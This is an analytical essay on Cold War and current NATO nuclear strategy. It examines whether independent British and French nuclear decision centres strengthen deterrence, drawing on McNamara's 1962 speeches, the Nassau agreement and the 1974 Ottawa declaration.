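# Do several independent decision centres strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence?

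## Alliance guarantees and the meaning of an independent decision centre

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Three members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the United States, the United Kingdom and France, have their own nuclear weapons, and each government can decide by itself to use them. Strategists have disagreed since about 1960 over whether this makes the alliance safer than it would be if the United States alone made the decision. In 1962 Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, called small national nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. In 1974 the NATO governments, including the United States, declared that the British and French forces added to the alliance's deterrence. NATO later argued that an attacker faces a harder calculation when it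 must predict the decisions of several governments rather than those of the United States alone.

### Deterrence, targets and first strikes

A threat deters when the attacker expects to lose more by attacking than he gains, that is, when p × L is greater than G. Here G is the gain he hopes for, L is the loss retaliation would inflict, and p is his estimate of the probability of retaliation. With nuclear weapons L is enormous, so most arguments about deterrence are about p, which strategists call credibility. It equals the probability that enough of the defender's weapons survive the attack, multiplied by the probability that the defender's government then chooses to fire them.

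Retaliation can target an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces (counterforce), or its cities and economy (countervalue). Counterforce requires many accurate warheads because every missile silo, airfield and submarine base is a separate aim point. Cities are few, large and fixed. A small nuclear force can therefore pose a serious countervalue threat but do little against a large opponent's arsenal.

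The extreme case of counterforce is the disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads make such a strike more tempting. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that one such missile can destroy the weapons in up to ten silos, and that leaders who fear this may feel pressure to launch first in a crisis. The remedy is a second-strike capability, a force that can absorb the attack and still reply. Submarines are the usual choice because an attacker has to find them first. Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times and relies on that one boat staying hidden. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UKs Nuclear Inventory Fact Sheet* (2020)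 describes this arrangement as a secure second-strike capability.

### The American guarantee

A state that threatens retaliation for an attack on itself has an obvious motive to carry out the threat. The motive is less obvious in extended deterrence, where the guarantor, in NATO the United States, threatens to retaliate on behalf of an ally. In the alliance's first years, this promise carried fairly little risk for Washington. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table of older estimates republished by an Indian disarmament coalition, lists 4,618 American warheads and 426 Soviet ones in 1956, and few of the Soviet weapons could have reached America. NATO also relied heavily on the promise, because Soviet conventional forces in central Europe looked stronger than the armies facing them. The alliance planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop an invasion by other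 means.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it put the Sputnik satellite into orbit with a rocket of the same family. By 1962 the Soviet stockpile had grown to about 3,300 warheads. That was only an eighth of the American total, but even a few dozen warheads on American cities would have been an unprecedented catastrophe. It was unclear whether Washington would accept that risk to punish an attack on Hamburg or Paris. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, raised this doubt with President Kennedy in 1961, asking in effect whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. In the terms set out above, the probability that an American president would retaliate on an ally's behalf may have fallen, even though the damage America could do had not.

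Doubts about the American guarantee did not prove that it would fail. Hundreds of thousands of American soldiers were stationed in Europe, and a Soviet attack would have killed many of them in its first days, so it was hard to imagine a president standing aside. Moscow also did not have to be certain of retaliation to fear it. Denis Healey, British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, later remarked that a 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured. If he was right, much of the demand for national nuclear forces came from the allies' anxiety rather than from any measurable weakness in deterrence.

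Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, distinguishes two allied worries in his preface to Hoell's *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (2026). The old one is that the United States would shrink from defending allies when its own territory is at risk. The newer one is that it may no longer have the political will to extend deterrence to them at all. The first worry remains even if a president means to honour the guarantee, because that president may still hesitate at the last moment. A European nuclear force might address one of these problems well and the other poorly, depending on how much American help it needs.

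### What counts as an independent decision centre

An independent decision centre is a government that can order the use of its own nuclear weapons without another government's consent. Within an alliance, it is also called a second centre. A practical test is whether the government could still launch its weapons if every allied government refused consent.

Hoell, writing for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the independent British and French systems of nuclear command and control "second centers". He argues that, because of them, an adversary has to consider that Britain or France might strike even if the United States or NATO hesitated, and has to expect retaliation from one ally even after destroying another's nuclear forces. The argument therefore covers both components of credibility, the will to use nuclear weapons and the survival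 of weapons to use.

Several arrangements resemble a second decision centre but do not qualify as one. The best known is nuclear sharing, under which American bombs are stored in allied countries for delivery by allied aircraft. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs are at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. The bombs stay in American custody until the US president releases them. A host government can refuse to let its aircraft take part in a nuclear mission, but it cannot start one. Britain, which controls the release of its own submarine-launched missiles, announced in June 2025 that it would also join the sharing arrangement and buy twelve F-35A aircraft for the role. From the early 2030s, these aircraft would carry American bombs that the British government cannot release.

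Under a related arrangement, dual-key weapons, one state owned the warhead, the other operated the missile, gun or aircraft, and both had to consent to its use. From 1958 to 1991, according to History in Pieces' *British nuclear warheads 1953-2013*, the United States held warheads in its own custody for delivery systems that British forces operated, most of them in Germany. Many were for short-range battlefield use. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the American stockpile inside the United Kingdom reached 300 to 400 weapons in the 1970s. Counting these weapons as British would have considerably overstated Britain's independent strength.

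A dual-key weapon can be fired only if Washington and London both agree, so its use can never be more likely than Washington's agreement alone. With two independent centres, either government can decide to retaliate, so retaliation is at least as likely as it would be if Washington alone decided, provided that the existence of the British force does not change Washington's behaviour. McNamara was in good part disputing this assumption when he objected to national forces.

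A jointly owned force would not have met the definition either. In the early 1960s American officials promoted a multilateral force, a fleet of surface ships with nuclear missiles and crews drawn from several NATO countries. The allies would have shared ownership and running costs, while the United States kept a veto over firing. The project was meant to give West Germany and other allies a part in nuclear affairs without giving them their own bombs, but it faded out in the mid-1960s before any ship was built for it. If the participants had later dropped the American veto and decided by vote, they would together have formed one new decision centre, regardless of how many countries took part.

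Spreading weapons over many launch sites does not create more decision centres. An attacker who wants to disarm the United States must find and destroy all its silos, submarines and bombers, which is militarily hard, but must judge the intentions of only one government.

China was an independent decision centre by the definition, but it was not a second centre for NATO. It has been a nuclear power since 1964, and Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives it 180 warheads in 1975, almost the same as France's 188. Soviet planners of the 1970s had every reason to take China into account, but no reason to think that an attack on West Germany would bring Chinese retaliation. Whether a nuclear power would retaliate for an ally is also a question for Britain and France, though to a lesser degree, because a government that can fire without permission may keep that ability for its own defence.

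### Britain and France: degrees of independence

France comes closest to complete independence. It produces its own warheads, missiles and submarines. Its current submarine missile, the M51, can carry up to six warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that a third version entered service in October 2025 and that the French procurement agency had already ordered a fourth from ArianeGroup. About 50 Rafale aircraft can also deliver a French nuclear cruise missile. France has deliberately kept its nuclear policy separate from NATO's, too. De Gaulle took the country out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and although it returned in 2009, it has remained outside the Nuclear Planning Group, where all the other allies discuss nuclear policy. The French president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. President Macron's forward deterrence policy of March 2026 gives European partners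 a part in French nuclear deterrence but does not change that rule.

Britain is a member of the Nuclear Planning Group and has assigned its submarine force to NATO since the 1960s. The terms go back to the Nassau Agreement of 1962 and allow London to act alone when supreme national interests are at stake. Assignment means that British planners coordinate with the alliance, but it does not give NATO or the United States the power to fire a British missile or forbid its firing. After Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, Allison, editor of the *UK Defence Journal*, reported that defence minister Luke Pollard had told Parliament in a written answer that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) agrees on the operational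 point that the Prime Minister can launch the missiles without any outside input. No crisis has tested this against American opposition, so the evidence consists of official statements and outside experts' knowledge of the system.

Britain does depend on the United States for supply. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, nuclear collaboration between the two countries resumed with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Britain has bought American submarine missiles since the 1960s, first Polaris and then Trident. Kristensen and Korda describe a common pool of missiles from which both navies draw, so Britain does not own a fixed set in the ordinary sense. The missiles return to the United States every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Britain makes its own warheads but buys American aeroshells, the casings that protect them on re-entry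 into the atmosphere. Its next warhead will use an aeroshell developed in parallel with an American one. In 2024 the two governments extended the 1958 agreement indefinitely, with clauses that make it difficult to terminate. Chatham House still sees a risk that Washington could disregard the agreement, or threaten to do so as leverage.

Whether a nuclear force is independent therefore depends on the time span considered. Britain's force is independent over the hours or days that a nuclear crisis might leave for a decision, because an American refusal would not stop a launch. It is not independent over decades, because it would run down without American maintenance, and Chatham House expects building a replacement for Trident at home to be slow and expensive. The maintenance cycle suggests that the decline would take years. France's force is independent over both time spans. The two doubts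 about the United States therefore have different implications for Britain. The British force is about as useful as the French one if an American president hesitates in the middle of a war. But if the United States withdraws from Europe for good, or turns hostile to British policy, that same event would threaten the force meant to insure Britain against it.

### The size of the forces

The table gives approximate numbers of warheads. The 1962 figures come from CNDP. The next set comes from Atomic Archive and is for 1975, the closest available year to NATO's 1974 declaration. The early 2026 figures are estimates of military stockpiles from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that has since been updated. They exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

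| | 1962 | 1975 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27,400 | 27,500 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 3,300 | 19,200 | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | 200 | 500 | 225 |
| France | 0 | 190 | 290 |

All of these figures are estimates, and researchers have revised some considerably. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the British peak of the 1970s at about 500 warheads, well above estimates made before new information became available. They date French warhead production from 1964, so France had no stockpile in 1962 even though it had tested a device in 1960. Current figures are becoming harder to check. Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, when it also raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too.

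In 1975 the British and French stockpiles together were less than 4 per cent the size of the Soviet one. In 2026 they are about 12 per cent the size of Russia's, because Moscow has dismantled most of its arsenal, while the British and French total has fallen only from roughly 690 warheads to 515. Stockpile size is a poor guide to how many warheads would survive a disarming first strike. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 of Britain's 225 warheads as operationally available, with about 40 on each submarine, so a surprise attack that destroyed everything in port could leave Britain with only the warheads on a single submarine.

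## McNamara's 1962 case for a single centre of control

McNamara argued against small national nuclear forces twice in 1962. On 5 May he addressed NATO's foreign and defence ministers in a closed meeting in Athens. On 16 June he gave a public version as the commencement address at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Atomic Archive's online copy misdates this speech to 9 July.

Both speeches defended the strategy of controlled response. If the Soviet Union launched a major attack on NATO, the United States would strike Soviet military forces and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. It would then use that threat to bargain for an end to the war. Earlier American plans had called for a single massive strike on bases and cities together, which would have left the president with little to bargain over.

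The two texts share most of their argument and many of their sentences. At Athens McNamara spoke of destroying enemy forces while trying to preserve allied society. At Ann Arbor he contrasted the enemy's forces with its civilian population, and the press called this the "no-cities" doctrine. The public speech at Ann Arbor also left out the casualty estimates he had given the ministers at Athens. He had told them that in a hypothetical war in 1966 a Soviet attack on military targets alone might kill 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans. An attack on cities as well might kill 75 million people in the United States and 115 million in Europe.

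These figures match the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a preliminary paper dated 17 February and later released from McNamara's files. It estimates the following deaths, in millions, after a Soviet first strike.

| Soviet targets | United States | Western Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military only, with airbursts over unprotected sites | 25 | 15 | 40 |
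| Military only, with ground bursts | 56 | 85 | 141 |
| Military and cities | 75 | 115 | 190 |

A warhead that explodes at ground level throws up radioactive debris, which can kill people far from the target. Soviet restraint towards cities would therefore save 150 million lives in the most favourable case, but only 49 million if Soviet commanders used ground bursts. The Pentagon analysts also assumed that about 80 per cent of Americans would have improvised fallout shelter. Without it, they expected American casualties to be 50 to 80 per cent higher.

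### From one target system to one commander

McNamara's starting point was that the targets in a general nuclear war form one "indivisible" system. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, he told his Ann Arbor audience that the Soviet forces aimed at the United States were also aimed at its allies (McNamara, 1962). Washington therefore had to deal with all Soviet forces, including those that could reach only Western Europe. The Pentagon's target list for mid-1967 shows the scale of the task, with 4,364 warheads assigned to 1,607 aim points in the Soviet bloc, only 200 of them urban and industrial. An ally that destroyed a few dozen of the military sites would hardly have reduced the threat to its own territory.

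His second premise was that the alliance's best hope in such a war was a centrally controlled campaign against all the enemy's vital nuclear forces, with reserves held back under the same control. Commanders would have to choose targets, time the attacks, find out what had survived and decide whether to strike again. The reserve had to consist of weapons that the president would not have to fire early for fear of losing them, and McNamara thought the missiles on Polaris submarines especially suitable.

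The reserve mattered because of the third premise, that threatened cities have bargaining value only while they stand. A Soviet government whose cities were intact would have a reason to spare American and European ones, because it could still lose its own. McNamara called this "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities".

An uncoordinated strike on Soviet cities could therefore wreck the bargain even if the United States had kept to it. McNamara concluded that the alliance needed unity of planning, concentrated executive authority and central direction.

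These premises support different degrees of centralisation. A shared target plan would prevent several allies from hitting the same airfield or missing another, and each government could keep the final decision over its own weapons. But Washington can promise to spare Soviet cities only if it can stop every allied force from attacking them, which requires control over firing as well as planning.

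### If an ally struck Moscow

Suppose that in 1966 the Soviet Union attacks NATO's military bases with airbursts and spares the cities. The United States strikes back at Soviet bases and missile sites. It holds back its Polaris missiles, which the Pentagon estimated could kill another 30 to 35 million people in the Soviet Union, and tells the Soviet leaders that their cities will survive as long as Western cities do. An allied government that has lost many of its own people and does not trust the bargain then uses its remaining bombers to destroy Moscow.

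The surviving Soviet leaders may not know whose bombers they were. If they do know, they may suspect that Washington approved the attack, or conclude that an American promise to spare cities is worthless because Washington cannot make its allies honour it. Moscow is also the seat of government and of the military command, so the people the Americans were negotiating with may be dead, and the officers who replace them may have neither the authority nor the communications to stop the war.

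The table allows a rough estimate of how many Western deaths the allied strike would add. Let q be the probability that the Soviet Union would have continued to spare Western cities without the strike, and r the probability that it spares them afterwards. The difference between the table's first and last rows is 150 million deaths, so the expected number of additional deaths is (q − r) × 150 million. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the strike adds 60 million deaths on average, or about 20 million with ground bursts. If restraint was unlikely from the start, with q at 0.1 and r at 0.05, the strike adds 7.5 million. If there was never any chance of restraint, it adds none.

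These probabilities are invented, and nobody has the evidence to estimate them. The example still shows that the strength of McNamara's objection depends on how likely controlled response was to work. Two-thirds of the additional deaths would be in Western Europe, so the ally would be risking mainly European lives. However, the calculation starts after deterrence has failed, so it leaves out any war that the prospect of an allied strike on Moscow might have prevented.

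### The four charges

McNamara concluded at Ann Arbor that limited nuclear capabilities operating independently were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent".

McNamara argued that independent national nuclear forces were dangerous because a major opponent that expected such a force to act independently would have a motive to destroy it first. Each additional national force would also encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Other critics feared the trigger strategy, in which a small nuclear power fires, or threatens to fire, to bring a larger ally into the war.

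McNamara called small nuclear forces expensive but gave no figures. That charge rests largely on his next one, that they were prone to obsolescence, because a force that becomes obsolete quickly needs replacing often. He thought them prone to obsolescence because they might be inaccurate, or vulnerable on the ground and in the air, and because a large opponent could take measures against them. Britain later faced a similar problem when it had to develop Chevaline, an upgrade to get its Polaris warheads past Moscow's missile defences.

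McNamara based the charge of lacking credibility on the targets a small power could choose. He called an attack on a large power's cities "tantamount to suicide", because the reply would destroy the small power. An attack on military targets would have a negligible effect on the war. Either way, the opponent could doubt that the small power would fire at all.

McNamara limited all four criticisms to forces "operating independently". Within a week he was using this qualification, which had looked minor in the speech, to exempt Britain from them.

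### Would the single centre act?

McNamara compared a well-directed American campaign with one that an ally had disrupted. European governments also had to consider that there might be no American campaign at all. In that case a British or French strike would disrupt nothing and might be the only retaliation the Soviet Union suffered.

McNamara said at Ann Arbor that American forces were ready to respond to Soviet nuclear strikes wherever they fell, both because of the treaty and because the character of nuclear war compelled it. He repeated the point to NATO ministers in December 1963. According to Coleman's transcript in *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*, he told them that no conflict in which Soviet medium-range missiles were appropriate targets could stay confined to Europe. If he was right, an American president would gain little by staying out of such a war.

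Controlled response was partly a reply to de Gaulle's question about New York and Paris. A president who could retaliate without automatically losing American cities would have less reason to hesitate. An allied force that might strike Moscow on its own would put those cities back in danger, and so could make the American guarantee less credible before any war began. This is the most serious form of the argument against a second centre, because it challenges the assumption that Washington would behave the same way with or without one. Controlled response might have reduced the losses the United States risked by honouring the guarantee, but even the favourable estimate for 1966 was 25 million American dead, about sixty times the country's losses in the Second World War.

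The allies could not control the American decision either. Successive presidents refused to give Britain a veto over American nuclear weapons, including those on British soil, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington. In 1958 a State Department official said the British feared that the United States might not come to their defence in time, or that it might involve them in a war it had started. In the Athens Guidelines, which ministers approved at the meeting where McNamara spoke, the United States and Britain promised to consult the alliance, "if time permits", before using nuclear weapons. A national nuclear force offered some protection if American help came too late, but it did not reduce the risk of being drawn into a war that the United States had started.

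### Could anyone control the war?

The other assumption was that governments could fight a nuclear war in stages and stop it. Washington would need working communications after hundreds of explosions, and reliable knowledge of what its strikes had destroyed. Soviet commanders would have to recognise that the attacks were aimed at military targets, although many bases lay close to cities, and choose restraint themselves.

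The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, an internal synopsis of McNamara's thinking, acknowledges that controlled response depended largely on informing potential enemies of American capabilities and intentions, in the expectation that they would act from rational self-interest. McNamara had warned at Ann Arbor that nations disturbingly often act on a misunderstanding of the facts, and that they misjudge how others will react. Such misunderstandings seem unlikely to become rarer once a war has begun.

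Others in the administration had doubts. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes a dispute over a draft statement of national security policy. Critics complained that the draft did not deal adequately with the problems of counterforce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected because they feared that too much inhibition would weaken the forces' offensive spirit, and some of them opposed the idea of "managing" a whole war to limit casualties.

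Even in Europe, American control was looser than McNamara's account of central direction implied. *su la testa europe nuclear weapons usa* (Gilan, 2013), a blog post that reproduces National Security Archive notes, puts the number of American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe at about 5,000 by May 1962. Host governments had a veto over the use of some of them, but NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, had the effective power to use them in an emergency. The administration therefore still had to centralise control within its own forces.

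The Pentagon's estimates give two further reasons for doubt. Its planners expected to assign 400 warheads to 100 hardened Soviet missile silos in 1967, but to destroy only 42 per cent of the silos with fifteen minutes' warning of a Soviet attack and 18 per cent with no warning. The estimates also suggest an advantage in striking first. If both sides used ground bursts against military targets, a Soviet first strike would kill 56 million Americans, compared with 26 million if the United States launched a surprise attack. McNamara presented controlled response as a reply to aggression, but a Soviet planner could reasonably see it as the basis for a disarming first strike.

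If it was impossible to control a nuclear war, there would be no bargain for an allied strike on Moscow to destroy, and McNamara's main reason for wanting a single centre would no longer hold. That alone is not a reason to have several centres, because an uncontrollable war would be a disaster no matter who fired.

### Kissinger's alternative

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had recently advised the Kennedy White House, replied to the administration's case in "NATO's Nuclear Dilemma" (*The Reporter*, 28 March 1963). He argued that the alliance could coordinate several nuclear centres politically without merging them under one command. Hoell lists the article among works arguing that some nuclear proliferation could be stabilising.

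Political coordination can address several of McNamara's concerns. Governments can agree in peacetime on which targets each force would attack and when they would consider using nuclear weapons, and they can agree to spare cities early in a war. Britain and France also had strong reasons to want American help if war came, and so to avoid actions that would forfeit it. On this view, an ally would attack Moscow in the middle of an American campaign only if its political relations with Washington had already broken down, so the way to prevent such an attack is to maintain those relations.

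The United States was in a weak position to reject this reasoning altogether. It was asking allies such as West Germany and Italy to trust consultation as a safeguard on American decisions they could not veto, so it could not easily argue that consultation would be worthless as a way to influence Britain and France.

Kissinger's proposal is weakest in the rare case for which a national force exists. A government keeps the power to fire alone because its allies might one day disagree with it about whether to fire, and coordination works best when they agree. A peacetime understanding would also be less likely to bind a government that believed its country was about to be destroyed. Kissinger's approach could make an uncoordinated strike less likely but could not rule it out. How much that remaining risk matters depends again on q, the chance that the Soviet Union would otherwise have spared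 the cities.

### The exemption for Britain

Ministers at Athens approved the guidelines on consultation, but McNamara's speech there was highly controversial, according to the notes that Gilan reproduces. The public version caused more trouble. French officials took it as an attack on the nuclear force they were building. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, complained privately that the speech had enraged the French and put his own government in difficulty. McNamara also urged the Europeans to strengthen their conventional forces, and some of them suspected that the United States was looking for a way to avoid using nuclear weapons on their behalf. In the United States, the public feared that talk of limited nuclear war would make such a war more likely, according to the introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

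On 23 June, a week after his Ann Arbor speech, McNamara said in a clarification that he had not been referring to Britain, because its bombers had long been part of a coordinated Anglo-American striking force and had their targets assigned on that basis. The Athens communiqué, reproduced in the NATO archives booklet *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), had already implied this by recording firm assurances from both Britain and the United States that their strategic forces would help defend the alliance.

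Exempting Britain narrowed McNamara's argument considerably. Britain was still an independent decision centre in 1962, despite its joint planning with the Americans. If coordinated targeting was enough to excuse Britain, then McNamara was now objecting only to governments that planned to fight separately, rather than to all governments able to do so. France might in principle have qualified for the same exemption by coordinating its targets with Washington, which is close to what Kissinger proposed nine months later. Coordination left the problem of a strike on Moscow unresolved, because a British prime minister could still depart from the joint plan.

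### From controlled response to assured destruction

McNamara soon put less weight on sparing cities. In December 1963 he told NATO ministers that even after the most effective Soviet surprise attack, the United States could kill over 100 million people in the Soviet Union and destroy more than half its industry. He therefore judged that a deliberate all-out attack was deterred as well as it could be. This measure of sufficiency became known as assured destruction. His January 1966 memorandum on strategic forces, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), assessed whether America's "Assured Destruction Forces" would be adequate against a larger Soviet threat than expected.

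In 1963 McNamara still supported damage limitation. He wanted enough weapons to attack every urgent Soviet military target, including the missiles that threatened Western Europe. But he conceded that the United States could not locate a significant number of Soviet missiles, which were on submarines or mobile launchers. However many weapons NATO bought, the Soviet Union would be able to kill tens of millions of Americans and somewhat more Western Europeans.

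This weakened one part of the case for a single centre. At Ann Arbor McNamara had said that weak national forces aimed at cities were unlikely to deter, while American power could limit the damage by destroying Soviet forces. Eighteen months later he was measuring American deterrence chiefly by the destruction of Soviet society. A small force aimed at cities now differed from the American one more in its size and ability to survive than in the kind of threat it posed. The bargaining argument was less affected. Neither side could disarm the other, so sparing each other's cities was one of the few remaining ways to limit the damage, and an uncoordinated attack on Moscow could still end that restraint.

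### Skybolt, Nassau and the French refusal

In 1960, two years before the Ann Arbor speech, President Eisenhower had promised Macmillan Skybolt, a ballistic missile that the United States was developing for launch from bombers. Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile and planned to rely on Skybolt to keep its ageing bombers useful, since a crew could fire it without flying through Soviet air defences. In late 1962 McNamara decided to cancel Skybolt. It was costly, its flight tests had failed, and he considered the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-based Polaris better value. Many in London suspected that he also wanted to end the British nuclear force, and the speech had given them reason to.

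Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December and insisted on Polaris instead. Under the Nassau Agreement, the United States would sell Britain the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO, except when supreme national interests were at stake.

Polaris met some of McNamara's criticisms. Putting the missiles on submarines reduced both the Soviet temptation to strike first and the risk of early obsolescence, and at Ann Arbor he had praised the American Polaris force for its invulnerability. But the Nassau agreement still gave Britain the kind of force he had attacked, one that was small, suited to threatening cities, and available for independent use. The supreme-interests clause allowed Britain to act alone in an emergency, when controlled response would most depend on British restraint.

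Kennedy's reasons were mainly political. Refusing Macmillan could have brought down a friendly government and seriously damaged relations with America's closest ally. Some of Kennedy's officials also hoped that the British submarines would eventually join the proposed multilateral force, under an American veto.

Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on similar terms. De Gaulle turned them down at a press conference on 14 January 1963, at which he also rejected Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. He said France had neither the submarines to carry the missiles nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them. He also objected in principle to placing French weapons in an integrated force. An escape clause did not reassure him, because he doubted that a government could withdraw its forces during a nuclear crisis.

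That left the multilateral force as Washington's main alternative to further national arsenals. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had offered sea-based medium-range missiles for it at Athens, and McNamara renewed the offer of a surface fleet in December 1963. He told ministers then that moving some of the alliance's strategic missiles to such a fleet would not change the character of a war, so the fleet's value was political. The American veto preserved a single centre of decision, but it also meant that the fleet could not reassure anyone who doubted that an American president would fire.

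Washington eventually gave up the fleet and offered its allies a larger part in nuclear planning. In May 1965 McNamara proposed a special committee of defence ministers. His proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington in April 1967. Britain took part while building its Polaris submarines, the first of which went on patrol in 1968. France stayed out and kept building its own force.

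## What NATO declared at Ottawa in 1974, and when uncertainty entered the argument

By 1974 Britain had four Polaris submarines, France was bringing its third missile submarine into service, and neither government showed any sign of giving up its weapons. NATO's foreign ministers met in Ottawa that June and approved a Declaration on Atlantic Relations, which heads of government signed in Brussels a week later. NATO (1974) described the British and French nuclear forces in the sixth paragraph as "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and as "contributing to the overall strengthening of the deterrence of the Alliance". By signing, the United States publicly endorsed the kind of force that its defence secretary had called dangerous twelve years earlier.

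None of the declaration's fourteen paragraphs contains the argument that several deciders make an attacker's calculations harder, though later writers often credit the declaration with it. The sixth paragraph does not mention uncertainty or separate decisions. The phrase "of their own" implies that the British and French forces added something to the American arsenal, but the allies did not specify what. The forces might have deterred attacks on Britain and France themselves, given Moscow more warheads to worry about, or kept retaliation possible if an American president held back.

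The passage is part of a sentence about sharing the burden of defence. In that sentence, the European members, who supplied three-quarters of NATO's conventional strength in Europe, undertook to keep making the necessary contribution, and nuclear forces are listed as something two of them already provided. In the next paragraph, the United States promised to keep enough troops in Europe to make deterrence credible. Many in Congress wanted to bring those troops home, so a list of European contributions was useful to the Nixon administration. The allies called the American nuclear forces and troops "indispensable", a word they did not apply to the British or French forces.

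In *The British Bomb and NATO*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Davis (2015) calls the passage a "less than ringing endorsement". His quotation stops before the words about strengthening the alliance's deterrence, which make the endorsement clearer than he suggests.

### Why Washington changed its position

The Kennedy administration originally wanted both the British and French nuclear forces to disappear. Hoell quotes a policy directive of April 1961 that called it desirable for Britain to leave "the nuclear deterrent business" in the long run and ruled out helping France acquire nuclear weapons. According to a State Department memorandum of May 1962, McNamara's criticisms at Athens applied "with equal force to the British", whatever he later said in public.

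American officials were divided over France even then. In April 1962 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, recorded that the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs favoured nuclear help for the French, while his own department opposed it. Supporters argued that American help would make the French programme cheaper, and that Paris could spend the savings on conventional forces. Kennedy thought that helping would only strengthen de Gaulle in pursuing his own policies. When Nixon took office in 1969, he could draw on the support for helping France that already existed in much of the Pentagon.

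By 1974 the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had weakened one of the main objections to the British and French forces. In the early 1960s the State Department had feared that a joint British and French force would make it harder to resist pressure for a West German one, and some officials thought a German bomb might provoke a Soviet first strike. The treaty reserved the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which included Britain and France. Britain joined at once. France stayed outside until 1992, although Hoell notes that it complied with the terms from 1968. West Germany signed in 1969, so Washington could speak well of the two existing forces with less risk of encouraging a third. The treaty did not imply that either force was useful, since it gave the Soviet Union and China the same status.

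Soviet parity weakened another objection, that an ally's independent strikes would spoil McNamara's controlled campaign against Soviet nuclear forces. That campaign had depended on a large American advantage, and at Ottawa the allies acknowledged that the strategic relationship between the superpowers had reached "a point of near equilibrium" over the previous ten years. Without the advantage, the campaign had little chance of disarming the Soviet Union, whatever an ally did. Parity also gave more force to de Gaulle's old question of whether an American president would risk New York for Paris, since the president now had even more to lose by defending Europe. But an allied strike on Moscow could still end Soviet restraint towards Western cities.

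According to Hoell, Nixon wanted a stronger French force because he thought it would improve the West's position against the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had written in 1963 that the real American objection to allied nuclear forces was less their ineffectiveness than the fear of being "drawn into a nuclear war against our will". Kissinger had also urged Washington to end its hostility to the French programme.

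American assistance to France began with talks in 1969 and at first concerned ballistic missiles. In 1973 the two governments extended it to more sensitive subjects, including warhead design. American law restricted the transfer of weapon secrets, so American scientists used a method called negative guidance, in which French specialists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The arrangement stayed secret until the political scientist Richard Ullman described it in 1989, and the historian William Burr later published many of the American documents. When Nixon signed the declaration in 1974, his government had been helping to improve one of the two forces for several years.

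The declaration came out of a diplomatic quarrel. In April 1973 Kissinger announced a "Year of Europe" and proposed a new Atlantic charter to settle the allies' disputes over defence, trade and money. Many Europeans resented his remark that the United States had global responsibilities while Europe had regional ones. In June Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war, and some allies feared that the superpowers were deciding Europe's security between themselves. In October, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert without consulting NATO first.

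The allies responded to these complaints in several passages of the declaration. They promised "frank and timely consultations" and stated that agreements to reduce the risk of war would not limit their freedom to use all their forces if attacked. The sentence on British and French weapons also suited this effort at reconciliation, because it gave both governments public recognition without requiring any military concession from the United States. Historians usually credit France's ambassador to NATO, François de Rose, with an important early draft. If he shaped this passage, the endorsement came partly from one of the governments it praised.

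### The British argument

A British memorandum of the same year, quoted by Davis, contains the reasoning missing from the Ottawa declaration. Writing for a House of Commons committee, the Ministry of Defence argued that the Polaris force gave the alliance "a separate centre of decision-making in Europe", and that Moscow could not ignore it. The ministry added that the force made NATO's deterrent more credible and gave Britain's European allies some insurance and reassurance in case the American guarantee weakened.

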